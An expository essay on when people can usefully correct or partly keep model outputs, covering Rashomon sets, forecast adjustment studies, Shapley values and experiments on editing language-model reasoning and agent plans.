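This is good evidence that people without training in machine learning can use the interface. It is weaker evidence that the method brings in expertise, because the researchers had told participants exactly what to look for, and spotting an orange square takes little knowledge of birds. Finding out that a model relies on something irrelevant is usually harder than correcting it.

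### Four engineers and a neural network

Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics*, tested people with relevant expertise: six engineers who specialised in writing rules to extract information from text. Their task was to find sentences in contracts that dealt with communication between the parties. Four used RulesLearner, a tool that showed them rules learned by an algorithm. These engineers could accept or reject each rule, or add and remove its conditions, and see how this affected performance on the training data. The other two wrote rules from scratch with a similar interface.

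Yang and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant sentences that get flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A neural network scored between 0.36 and 0.44, depending on its size. After about 30 minutes, one of the four engineers with RulesLearner beat it with 0.55. Another scored 0.39, within the network's range, and the remaining two did worse. Judging from the paper's averages, the four averaged about 0.35, slightly below the network's range. Of the two who wrote rules from scratch, the one with similar experience scored 0.22, and the one with over ten years of experience scored 0.56.

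The engineers did better as a group. Yang and colleagues combined the rules of every possible trio, and three of the four trios scored 0.55 while the other scored 0.42. But the best engineer belongs to exactly three of the four trios and also scored 0.55 alone. It seems likely that those trios did well mainly because of that person, in which case pooling added little to the best individual's work. (The paper also gives a percentage improvement over the network, but the numbers just repeat the network's own range of F1 scores.)

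With so few people, one unusually good or bad participant could reverse the result. The experiment is still valuable because the engineers had to find rules that would work under new conditions, as someone with an outdated model must. The training sentences came from IBM's procurement contracts, and the test sentences came from other companies' contracts. One engineer's rules scored 0.78 on the training data but 0.11 on the test. She said afterwards that she hadn't worked with this category before, and Yang and colleagues suspect that she relied on the training score shown on the screen.

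### When the world has changed

Rudin and colleagues argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that people can get models that suit their preferences without losing performance. On the old data, this is nearly true by definition for any model in the Rashomon set, which includes only models that perform almost as well as the best one. But the set may not contain the model a person wants. Rudin and colleagues note that it can be very small when outcomes follow a complicated rule without any randomness, though they think most real tabular datasets leave plenty of choice.

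A bigger problem is that performance on old data may no longer be the right test. In the lender example, half of the borrowers have variable-rate loans. Interest rates have risen sharply, and a loan officer correctly expects that 50% of these borrowers, rather than 30%, will now default. On the old data, a model that predicts 50% for them has an extra loss of 0.041, about eight times the set's limit, so the set excludes the right model. If the officer requests 50% and the other weights stay fixed, the software returns about 37%.

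The compromise recovers more than half of the lost accuracy on new loans, cutting the extra loss from 0.044 with the old model to 0.018. But the limit on how far the model could move came from loans made under the old interest rates. A hard constraint or a hand edit would let the officer enter 50%. The tool would then show that accuracy on old loans had fallen, and the officer might wrongly undo the change.

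Being in the set doesn't show that an assumption is right either. If only 1% of borrowers had variable-rate loans, the set would contain models that predict 30%, 50% and 70%. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) gives an example with policies, which are rules for choosing the next action in a task. Five policies behaved identically on a task with five jobs, so no amount of data from that task could have shown which would succeed most often with more jobs. When the researchers increased the number of jobs to between six and ten, the policies behaved differently and had different success rates.

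Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that a Rashomon set can survive some changes in the world. Suppose the mix of cases changes from $D$ to $D'$, but cases with the same inputs still have the same chance of each outcome. If

$$KL(D \,\|\, D') \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{8}$$

then every model whose loss was within $\epsilon/2$ of the best before the change is within $\epsilon$ of the best afterwards. The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

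The theorem covers only very small changes. With $\epsilon$ at two percentage points of error, the right-hand side is 0.00005. If only the share of variable-rate borrowers changes, that share can rise from 50% to at most about 50.5%. Larger shifts may also be harmless, but the theorem doesn't cover them. It doesn't apply to the lender's problem at all, because borrowers with the same inputs have become more likely to default.

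### What could support the new assumption

Recent data are the most direct test. Among 50 new variable-rate loans with known outcomes, the lender should expect about 15 defaults if the old rate of 30% still holds and 25 if the officer's estimate of 50% is right. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so even a small sample could distinguish the two rates. If the officer expected 35% instead, the lender would need about 750 loans to distinguish that rate from 30% with similar confidence. Loans also take months or years to default, and by then the lender will have approved many more.

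Until enough outcomes arrive, a person has to justify a change by stating a causal reason for it. A general prediction that defaults will go up is hard to check. A more specific explanation is that higher interest rates increase the payments on variable-rate loans, so those borrowers will miss more payments while fixed-rate borrowers won't. A lender can use this explanation to identify which weight to change, and can check it early because borrowers usually miss payments before they default. If fixed-rate borrowers start missing payments too, the cause is probably something else, such as a recession, and changing one weight wouldn't be the right fix.

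The lender can then run the old and new models side by side on new cases for a trial period, recording both predictions before the outcomes are known. It should decide in advance when to compare the results and how large a difference would justify switching. If the lender rejects everyone the new model rates as risky, it will never learn whether those people would have repaid. It therefore has to keep approving some of the loans on which the two models disagree, and accept the losses if the officer turns out to be right.

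The Rashomon set can still help at this stage, because an organisation can switch to another model in the set without retraining. Hsu and colleagues describe organisations doing this after discovering a model's weaknesses through its results on recent data, monitoring, audits and complaints from experts. They discuss deliberate attacks, but an outdated assumption could be discovered in the same way. The lender could also recompute the set on recent loans once it has enough of them, so that the set no longer excludes the officer's model on outdated grounds.

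### Errors already in the old data

Constraints can still be useful when the world hasn't changed, because old data contain mistakes and a constraint can stop a model from learning them. Rudin and colleagues write that domain knowledge can make up for missing or faulty data. The sepsis records, for example, included body temperatures as low as 10°F, which must be errors. A doctor who requires the model to predict sensible risks at such extremes protects future patients from those errors. The asthma records may all have been accurate, but they described patients who had already received extra care, so they could not show what would happen without it.

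This is a strong argument for letting people add constraints, but it makes the old data even less reliable for checking whether a constraint is right. If test cases contain the same errors as the training cases, a model that has learned the errors will score better than one that hasn't. Deleting the asthma effect could lower accuracy on the old records and still be safer for admissions. Wang and colleagues say further experiments are needed to find out whether asthma should have no effect on the predicted risk or raise it.

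A Rashomon set computed from faulty data may contain no model with the correction a person wants to make. Donnelly and colleagues used Proto-RSet on a model that classifies skin lesions, and found ten prototypes that duplicated others or didn't focus on the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy on test images from 70.4% to 71.0%. According to Proto-RSet, every good model used the tenth. When they removed it anyway, along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

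Donnelly and colleagues present this as a warning that saved the user from a bad decision, and they may be right. But they had picked out that prototype because it seemed to rely on something irrelevant. If the surroundings of a lesion reveal the diagnosis throughout this collection of images, a model that stops using them will lose accuracy on the test images too. Testing both versions on photographs from a different clinic would help show whether the prototype had captured something about the disease or about how these photographs were taken.

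## When should a person rely on only part of a model's output?

Someone making a single decision rarely has the data or time to refit a model, but they may be able to keep the part of its output they trust and supply the rest themselves. The baker did this by keeping the baseline of 200 loaves and adding the wedding order. Whether this is safe depends partly on what kind of part they keep.

The model adds the baseline to other terms, so the baseline's meaning depends on what those terms cover. It represents an ordinary weekday only because the model has separate terms for weekends and promotions.

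Other models make several predictions about one case. A hospital's model might predict both a patient's risk of needing intensive care and the length of their stay. A doctor could use the risk and ignore the length of stay, perhaps because the ward has just changed its rules for sending patients home. The two predictions are about different things, so each makes sense without the other. But the model may compute both from the same inputs, so one wrong input can make both wrong.

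A part can also be an intermediate result, such as a measurement or an outlined region. Suppose a program outlines a lump on a scan, measures its diameter and then predicts whether the lump is cancerous. A radiologist can keep the outline and the diameter and make the diagnosis herself. She can check the outline by looking at the scan, which she can't do with the prediction.

### Two risks in one number

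Some systems combine several predictions before anyone sees them. The Allegheny tool, for example, displayed only the highest score. Suppose a hospital scores each patient's risk of bleeding and risk of infection from 1 to 20 and shows nurses only the higher score. A nurse knows that a doctor has just stopped a patient's blood thinner, which isn't in the model's data, and that the bleeding score should now be 4.

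| Patient | Bleeding | Infection | Displayed score | Score with bleeding at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| C | 16 | 12 | 16 | 12 |

All three patients look the same on the nurse's screen, but her information should change the score a lot for patient A and not at all for patient B. Thirty-one pairs of whole numbers have a maximum of 16. After her correction, the score could be anything from 4 to 16.

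A sum would be easier to adjust than a maximum. If the hospital added the two scores, and the nurse knew that stopping the drug takes 12 points off the bleeding score, she could subtract 12 from the total without knowing the infection score. With a maximum, she needs to see both scores, which would add only one number to the screen.

### What makes a part safe to keep

A person can safely keep part of a model's output if that part has a meaning by itself, does not depend on the faulty input, and does not already include what the person is about to add. The bakery always ran its promotions at weekends, so its data could not separate the effect of promotions from the effect of weekends, and neither estimate had a meaning by itself.

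When an input is faulty, a person can check which parts of the output depend on it. Suppose the lump in the scan is 24 pixels wide, and somebody has recorded the scale as 1 millimetre per pixel when it is really 0.5. The program reports a diameter of 24 millimetres instead of 12, and uses that diameter to predict cancer. If the outlining step uses only the pixels, the outline is still correct. The radiologist can keep it, recalculate the diameter and ignore the prediction.

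Dependence is harder to spot when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose promotions work better at the bakery on weekends, so the model has an extra term that applies only when both happen:

200 (baseline) + 40 (weekend) + 60 (promotion) + 30 (weekend promotion) = 330 loaves

If the baker cancels Saturday's promotion and drops only the term called "promotion", the forecast is 270. Rerunning the model without the promotion gives 240, because the last term also depends on the promotion. To remove the promotion by hand, the baker has to find every term that uses it, which is easy with four terms but much harder with forty.

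Double counting is a different mistake, because the part itself can be perfectly accurate. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A model sees a shadow on the x-ray that is six times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. It multiplies the odds by 6 and reports a risk of 40%. The doctor knows about a symptom that is not in the file, which is three times as common in people with the disease. If the shadow and the symptom are independent given the patient's true condition, the right calculation is

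$$\frac{1}{9} \times 6 \times 3 = 2$$

which is a risk of 67%. But the doctor has looked at the x-ray too. If she starts from the model's 40% and then allows for both the symptom and the shadow, she multiplies by 6 a second time. The odds become 12 to 1 and the risk 92%.

Radiologists seem to make this kind of mistake. According to a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists failed to allow for the correlation between their own information and the AI's predictions, and gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call the first mistake correlation neglect. In their model, whether AI assistance helps depends on two main forces, one of which is how much the AI's information adds to what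 the person already has.

The information a doctor and a model use from the same x-ray usually overlaps, but seldom completely. A doctor who reads the x-ray differently from the model may have noticed something real, so she shouldn't always ignore her own reading. She should count only what her reading adds to the model's, which is hard to judge without knowing what the model used.

### Shapley values are not removable parts

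Many models have no separate terms to display, so developers often add a program that divides a finished prediction among the inputs, a technique known as post-hoc attribution. The result can look just like an additive model's display, with a number beside each input, so people may be tempted to cross out one number and keep the others.

A common version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley invented for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. The program switches the inputs from a reference value to their actual values, one at a time and in every possible order. The Shapley value of input $j$ is the average change in the prediction when its turn comes:

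$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $k$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ have their actual values.

In the bakery model with the interaction, the reference is an ordinary weekday without a promotion. If the promotion is added first, it raises the forecast from 200 loaves to 260. If the weekend is added first, the promotion raises the forecast from 240 to 330. The promotion's Shapley value is the average of those two increases, 60 and 90, which is 75. The weekend's is 55. Together they account for all 130 loaves above the reference forecast.

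If the promotion is off and the baker subtracts its 75 loaves, the forecast is 255, but rerunning the model without the promotion gives 240. The 15-loaf difference is the half of the interaction that the Shapley calculation assigned to the weekend, even though the whole interaction disappears without the promotion.

Subtraction can also fail without any interaction, because many programs use the average of past cases as the reference. In an additive model with weights $w_j$, the Shapley value is then

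$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the input's average. In the original bakery model, which forecast 300 loaves, suppose one past day in three had a promotion. The promotion's Shapley value is 60 × (1 − 1/3) = 40. Subtracting it leaves 260 loaves, which is the forecast for a day with a third of a promotion.

"Without the promotion" could also mean refitting the model without this input, which would usually give yet another number because the other weights would change too. A Shapley value can help someone decide which input to check first, but they would need to rerun the model to find the forecast without that input.

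### Adjusting company forecasts

Sales forecasters have long combined a statistical baseline with their own knowledge. A computer extrapolates each product's past sales, and planners adjust the result for things the sales history cannot show, such as a promotion next month. Adding 500 units for a named promotion is partial use of the computer's forecast, while typing in a new total is an override. Company records often contain only the forecasts before and after the planner's change, so researchers can't always tell which happened.

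Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' adjustments to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve a forecast, and were more often in the wrong direction.

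*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper, describes the same companies in more detail. Three were manufacturers (of pharmaceuticals, food and household products) with monthly forecasts, and one was a retailer with weekly forecasts. Staff from marketing, sales, production and forecasting usually met to review the computer's forecasts. They discussed promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and news about customers. The table shows the average gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales, before and after staff adjusted the forecasts. The averages leave out the most extreme 2% of values.

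| Adjustment | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose by a third, so some of these adjustments must have been far too large. The retailer's upward adjustments roughly doubled both the median and the average error.

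Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast between raising and lowering forecasts. A forecast of 200 when the shop sells 100 is off by 100%, but a forecast of 100 when it sells 200 is off by only 50%. Still, planners also got the direction wrong more often when they raised forecasts, and that doesn't depend on how one measures the size of an error. Among the manufacturers, 34% of upward adjustments went the wrong way, with sales below the computer's forecast, compared with 28% of downward ones. For the retailer, the figures were 51% and 21%.

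How often planners chose the right direction also depended on the size of the adjustment. Smaller adjustments were those below the median for each company and direction, and larger ones were those above it. The manufacturers' planners chose the right direction for 55% of their smaller upward adjustments, barely better than chance, and for 74% of the larger ones. For downward adjustments, the figures were 63% and 79%. The retailer's planners were right about only 36% of their smaller upward adjustments.

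A likely explanation is that planners make large adjustments when they have reliable information and small ones when they have only a hunch. Fildes and colleagues use the size of an adjustment as a stand-in for how reliable the information was, since nobody had recorded that directly. If they are right, banning small adjustments could help by stopping planners from acting on hunches. But a planner who got round the ban by turning a 5% hunch into a 20% adjustment would make the forecast worse. Large adjustments were also more biased towards high sales, so planners exaggerated the effect of even real news.

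Fildes and colleagues review experiments suggesting that people make unnecessary adjustments to forecasts partly because they see patterns in random variation. In one experiment, participants kept adjusting even though a display showed that this was making their forecasts worse and costing them money. Forecasters in companies may have other motives. Those at the four companies said they were aiming for accuracy, but in an earlier study of a multinational, 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts.

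Bad timing does not explain the mistakes well. If planners had been right about a promotion but expected it a month early, their next adjustment should usually have gone the right way. But after the manufacturers' planners adjusted in the wrong direction, their next adjustment also went the wrong way 33% of the time, about the same as their overall rate of 32%.

Double counting may have contributed to the upward bias, though the study did not test this. A forecast based only on past sales already includes the extra sales from past promotions. If a bakery sells 200 loaves on most days but 260 on the one day in four with a promotion, a simple average gives a baseline of 215. A planner who adds 60 for the next promotion gets 275, which is 15 too many.

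The part of a model's output that a person keeps also has to be accurate enough to be useful. In the table, the retailer's downward adjustments cut the average error from the computer's 40.9% to 28.5%, but repeating the last observed sales would have given 24.5%. Fildes and colleagues suspect that planners were sometimes reacting to a poor statistical forecast rather than to news about the market. If so, a better statistical model would help more than better adjustments.

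*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), a summary of the project for practitioners, overstates how common adjustment was. It says 75% of forecasts were adjusted. That cannot be true of all 60,000, because the retailer supplied most of them and adjusted only 8% to 14%, depending on the product group. Together, the three manufacturers adjusted about 70% of theirs.

Later work supports the main pattern but makes the benefits look modest. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of products, though results varied between datasets. In a related 2023 article for practitioners, *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, they report that downward adjustments were generally more successful in the six datasets they examined. The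 pooled data were already public and may include some of the original companies, so this work is not a fully independent replication.

Similar textbook advice appears in OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, which recommends adjusting a forecast only for important information that the statistical model lacks, avoiding small adjustments, and making people document and justify each change. Writing "+500, spring promotion" instead of just a new total also lets a colleague check whether the model already accounted for the promotion.

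### Averaging when there is nothing to add

Planners can misjudge how much their news is worth, but people also make the mistake of giving their own forecast the same weight whether or not they have any news. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this naïve advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, which reports the 20-product experiments described earlier.

A simple calculation shows why a constant weight is costly. Suppose an algorithm's forecast is right except for a piece of news worth $z$ loaves. The baker knows the news, but their forecast of total sales has a random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the final forecast gives the baker a weight of $w$ and the algorithm $1-w$, the expected squared error is

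$$(1-w)^2 z^2 + w^2\sigma^2$$

and the weight that makes this smallest is

$$w^* = \frac{z^2}{z^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma$ at 20 loaves, the best weight is 0 on a day without news, 0.2 when the news is worth 10 loaves and 0.9 when it is worth 60. No constant weight comes close to suiting all three days. The baker could also keep the algorithm's forecast and add only their estimate of the news. If that estimate is typically off by 10 loaves, the typical (root mean squared) errors are:

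| Method | No news | News worth 60 loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the algorithm | 0 | 60 |
| Always average half and half | 10 | 32 |
| Average with the best weight for that day | 0 | 19 |
| Add only the news | 0 | 10 |

In this example, adding only the news works better than even perfect averaging. This illustrates the argument in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* for asking people only for an adjustment.

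However, people have some reason to average when they can't tell what information an algorithm uses. If the algorithm has already allowed for the news, a baker who adjusts for it again forecasts 60 loaves too many, while one who averages two forecasts of total sales is typically off by only 10. Feature transparency helped in the second experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, perhaps because it let people see which of their own facts the algorithm lacked.

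In the third experiment, steering people towards using only their private information cut error by 34%. If the same reduction applied in the first experiment, which is far from certain, it would remove most or all of the damage that averaging did there. Undoing a 20% increase in error takes a reduction of about 17%, and undoing a 61% increase takes about 38%.

The manufacturers' planners do not fit this account neatly. Someone who always averages would adjust too little when the news is important. The planners often lowered forecasts too little (47% of downward adjustments, compared with 25% that went too far). But when they were right to raise a forecast, they raised it too much about as often as too little. Optimism explains both results better than averaging does. A company may therefore need to correct its planners' estimates of what a promotion is worth, as well as ask them for an adjustment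 rather than a total.

### Are people more accurate when they can modify an algorithm?

Letting people change an algorithm's forecasts can make them more willing to use it at all, a benefit separate from any private information they add. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested this in three studies. Participants forecast outcomes for money and chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. Some could modify the algorithm's forecasts if they chose it.

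People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify it, even if they could make only very small changes. The amount they could change made relatively little difference to their choice, so they seemed to want some control rather than a lot of it.

Participants in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* who could modify the algorithm also performed better as a result. It would be easy to conclude that their modifications improved the forecasts, but this does not follow. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 22 points on average and the algorithm's by 17, and that people who modify the algorithm's forecasts make them slightly worse, with an error of 18. If half of the people choose an algorithm they can't change, the average error across everyone is

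0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 17 = 19.5

If three quarters choose one they can change, it is

0.25 × 22 + 0.75 × 18 = 19.0

These invented numbers show how a group can become more accurate because more people stop relying on their own, less accurate forecasts, even though modifying the algorithm's forecasts makes them worse on average. An organisation that can require its staff to use the algorithm would do better still, at 17, so the group's gain is augmentation without synergy, in the terms used earlier. Finding out whether the modifications helped would require comparing the modified forecasts with the same forecasts before anyone changed them, as the company studies did.

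Limiting modifications limits the harm they can do. If nobody can move a forecast by more than 5 points, no modification can add more than 5 points to its error. But the limit also restricts people to small changes, which were the least useful kind in the company data, and prevents the large ones they need to make when they have valuable private information. A baker who may change the forecast by at most 10 loaves can't take off 60 for a cancelled promotion. To account for the cancellation, the bakery would need to let the baker correct the promotion input and rerun the model, whatever limit it sets on changes to the final number.

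## Can people correct and rerun a language model in the same way?

The baker could also ask a language model how many loaves to bake on Saturday. Suppose the software puts the shop's planning document in the prompt, which is the text the model starts from, and the model writes:

1. An ordinary weekday sells 200 loaves.
2. A weekend adds 40.
3. The document lists a promotion, which adds 60.
4. The answer is 300.

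The promotion has been cancelled, so the baker changes step 3 to "The promotion is cancelled and adds nothing", deletes step 4 and asks the model to continue. An additive model with its promotion input set to "no" would always return 240. A language model might also return 240, or it might write "Wait, the document lists a promotion" and go back to 300.

A language model writes text in small pieces, called tokens, and computes each one from all the text so far. That text includes the model's written reasoning steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, so changing one step can change everything after it. But the text also includes the prompt, and the model may be able to get from the prompt to an answer without using that step.

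People can correct a language model in at least four places:

| What the person changes | What the model recomputes | How to tell that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in the prompt or a retrieved document | All the reasoning and the answer | Compare answers over several runs |
| A step in its plan or reasoning | Everything after that step | Check that later steps use the new value, then compare answers over several runs |
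| A named concept, if the model has a concept bottleneck | Only the final answer | Compare the answer before and after |
| An internal feature (steering) | Every later calculation inside the model | Compare outputs with and without the change |

### Correcting the prompt

Correcting the planning document is the closest equivalent of input correction, but the baker has to change every copy of the fact. If the software has also retrieved an email about the promotion, correcting only the document leaves the model with two sources that disagree, like the court file that combined one prior offence with "three or more".

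Reading the new reasoning does not reliably show whether the correction worked. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a case where a misleading hint in the prompt changed a model's answer, while the written reasoning stayed nearly the same and never mentioned the hint. A true correction could presumably also change the answer without showing in the reasoning, so the baker should check the answer as well as the steps.

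### Does the answer depend on the step?

Correcting a step in a model's reasoning fixes the answer only if the answer depends on that step. Researchers usually test this by putting a mistake into the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) uses a puzzle in which a model tracks four letters through 2 to 24 swaps between boxes and writes down the full arrangement after each swap. For example, if the boxes hold A B C D, swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B A C D. Xin replaces that arrangement with a wrong one, such as B A D C, and lets the model continue. If the only remaining swap is between boxes 2 and 3, a model that uses the edited step answers B D A C, while one that works from the original puzzle answers B C A D.

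In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the edited step 16% to 18% of the time for models with 0.6 billion parameters, and 97% to 100% of the time for those with 14 billion. Most of the small models' other answers matched neither arrangement, so these models were mainly failing at the puzzle rather than ignoring the edit. The larger models depended on the written steps because, without writing them, they did no better than guessing on puzzles with four or more swaps.

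On easier problems, models often don't need a given step to reach the right answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The changed step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

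Jia and Mu attribute almost all of this variation to the difficulty of the task rather than the kind of change. But on the arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, false statements in words produced wrong answers at most 24% of the time, while altered numbers did so 64.5% of the time. The figures come from separate sets of runs, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, changing the number itself is more likely to work as a correction to a calculation than adding a sentence saying that the number is wrong.

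Models trained to reason at length are even harder to divert. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine of them by inserting wrong steps, false facts, irrelevant text and other changes into their reasoning. Most of the models nearly always recovered. When the change came 30% of the way through the reasoning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still solved 65% of the problems and one with 32 billion solved 99%.

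Models often wrote something like "Wait" just after the change and then checked it. In one example, a model did this with a correct step that another model had written, and accepted the step after checking. This is encouraging for people who want to insert a true correction.

Rewording the reasoning without changing its content did the most consistent damage. The new wording removed most expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style and made more mistakes. A person who tidies up the rest of a model's reasoning while correcting one step could do similar harm.

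These results are consistent if an answer depends on a step only when the model has no other way to reach that answer. This would also explain the finding by Lanham and colleagues (2023), cited by Xin, that larger models often depend less on their written reasoning, since larger models can solve more problems without it. Xin adds that an inserted mistake in a maths solution usually contradicts information in the question, so a capable model can recalculate and recover. In the bakery example, the baker's correction contradicts the planning document, so it looks just like an inserted mistake to the model. Correcting both the document and the step removes the conflict.

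However, Jia and Mu, and von Recum and colleagues, used only problems the models had already solved, so a model could recover by returning to an answer it could already reach. People usually correct a step because the model has gone wrong, and then the model may be unable to reach the right answer without the correction. A model might therefore accept good corrections more readily than these recovery rates suggest.

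The models in these tests are also small by current standards. When Xin's puzzle had only two swaps, the smallest Qwen3 model solved 9% of the puzzles without writing any steps, and the largest solved 58% (after the usual further training). If bigger models can solve longer puzzles without writing steps, editing their written steps will become less effective.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers also test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning by cutting off part of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need the missing part. A changed answer is harder to interpret because the cut also removes information, and *CRoS* (2026) points out that the model may then have to guess.

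Developers could try to make models more responsive to edits by rewarding them in training when their answers depend on their reasoning, but *CRoS* found that this can backfire. Models rewarded for changing their answers after their reasoning was truncated wrote shorter and less informative reasoning. Those rewarded for changing their answers after a mistake was inserted explored less and corrected themselves less. A model trained this way might follow a person's bad corrections as closely as the good ones.

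The effect of a correction also depends on where in the reasoning the person makes it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that after a certain point in a model's reasoning, the remaining steps have little effect on the final answer, so correcting one of them may not change it. Von Recum and colleagues likewise found that earlier changes affected the answer more. But *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that models settled on an answer early in their reasoning less than 5% of the time, so this point may come late or vary a lot between models.

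Garcia's main result is that smaller models often repeat the answer on the last line of a solution, even when it contradicts the steps before it. When he gave models complete solutions with correct steps but a wrong final answer, those with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time, compared with 30% for a model with 14 billion and about 1% for one with 32 billion.

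The same effect can mislead researchers about which steps matter. Garcia corrupted the last third of the steps in school maths solutions. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when that part included the final answer, but by only 4 points when he removed the answer line first. Most of the 76-point drop therefore came from corrupting the answer line rather than the reasoning before it.

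If the baker corrects step 3 but leaves "The answer is 300" at the end, a small model may well repeat 300. The baker should delete everything after the corrected step before the model continues.

### Was it the edit or luck?

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model gets a certain problem right 40% of the time. If someone sees a wrong answer, makes a useless edit and reruns the model, there is a 40% chance that the new answer will be right and the edit will seem to have worked. If the person tries three useless edits, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

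Researchers can turn this randomness off, as Xin and Garcia did, by always taking the most likely token. This makes a run repeatable but shows only one of the many continuations the model could produce in ordinary use.

A better comparison keeps the randomness and cuts the original reasoning at the same place in two sets of runs. In one set the model continues from the edited step, and in the other it continues from the unedited step. With $n$ runs in each set, the estimated effect is

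$$\frac{\text{right answers with the edit}}{n} - \frac{\text{right answers without it}}{n}$$

Suppose 17 of 20 runs are right with the edit and 8 of 20 without it. The difference is 45 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If the counts were 10 and 8, nobody could tell whether the edit had helped.

A third set of runs, in which someone rewords the step without changing its meaning, would show whether the interruption or the new style has an effect. Von Recum and colleagues used a similar design. They sampled eight continuations after each change, including harmless changes. In their main measure, they counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight were right.

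Running a model 60 times makes more sense for the company that builds the editing tool, or before a decision with serious consequences, than for a baker planning one Saturday. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, only how the edit should change the model's answer. The baker knows that cancelling the promotion should remove 60 loaves, so it is enough to count how often the answer becomes 240.

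### What happens when people edit?

Software made the edits in most of these tests, but in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), people made the corrections. Eighty online participants checked a model's solutions to four school maths problems. Two of the solutions were right and two were wrong. If participants thought a solution was wrong, they wrote feedback on the step with the mistake. The model kept the steps before that one and regenerated the rest, which is a form of partial use.

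One group saw ordinary reasoning, and the other saw solutions divided into self-contained steps, with links showing which steps depended on which. People who saw the structured format rated it as more useful and easier to use, but they did no better at judging the solutions. They judged 62% correctly, compared with 68% for the group that saw ordinary reasoning, a difference that was not significant. Someone who accepted every solution would have scored 50%.

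Most of the difficulty was in noticing mistakes. Only 13 of the 37 people who saw the structured format, and 24 of the 43 who saw ordinary reasoning, ever spotted a wrong solution. Feedback from those people led to a right answer 36% of the time with the structured format and 60% of the time with ordinary reasoning. Across each whole group, people therefore fixed at most about 13% and 33% of the wrong answers, respectively.

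The structured solutions were about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests the extra length may have cancelled out their benefits. This resembles the apartment experiments, where extra information seemed to distract people from an obvious problem.

It is also unclear how much the feedback helped. The experiment had no group for which the software regenerated the remaining steps without feedback, and regenerating alone might have corrected some answers. No one solved the problems without the model, either. The model alone gets about 95% of this kind of problem right, so someone using it normally would see far fewer mistakes than the participants did, and changing a right answer by accident would be a bigger risk.

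A larger experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), let people edit the plans of an agent, a language model that can take actions with software tools. The 248 participants worked with an agent in a simulation on six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and booking flights. The agent first wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check and change each action, do both, or do neither.

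| What people could change | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% |
| Actions only | 3.8 | 53% |
| Plan only | 3.6 | 47% |
| Plan and actions | 3.7 | 56% |

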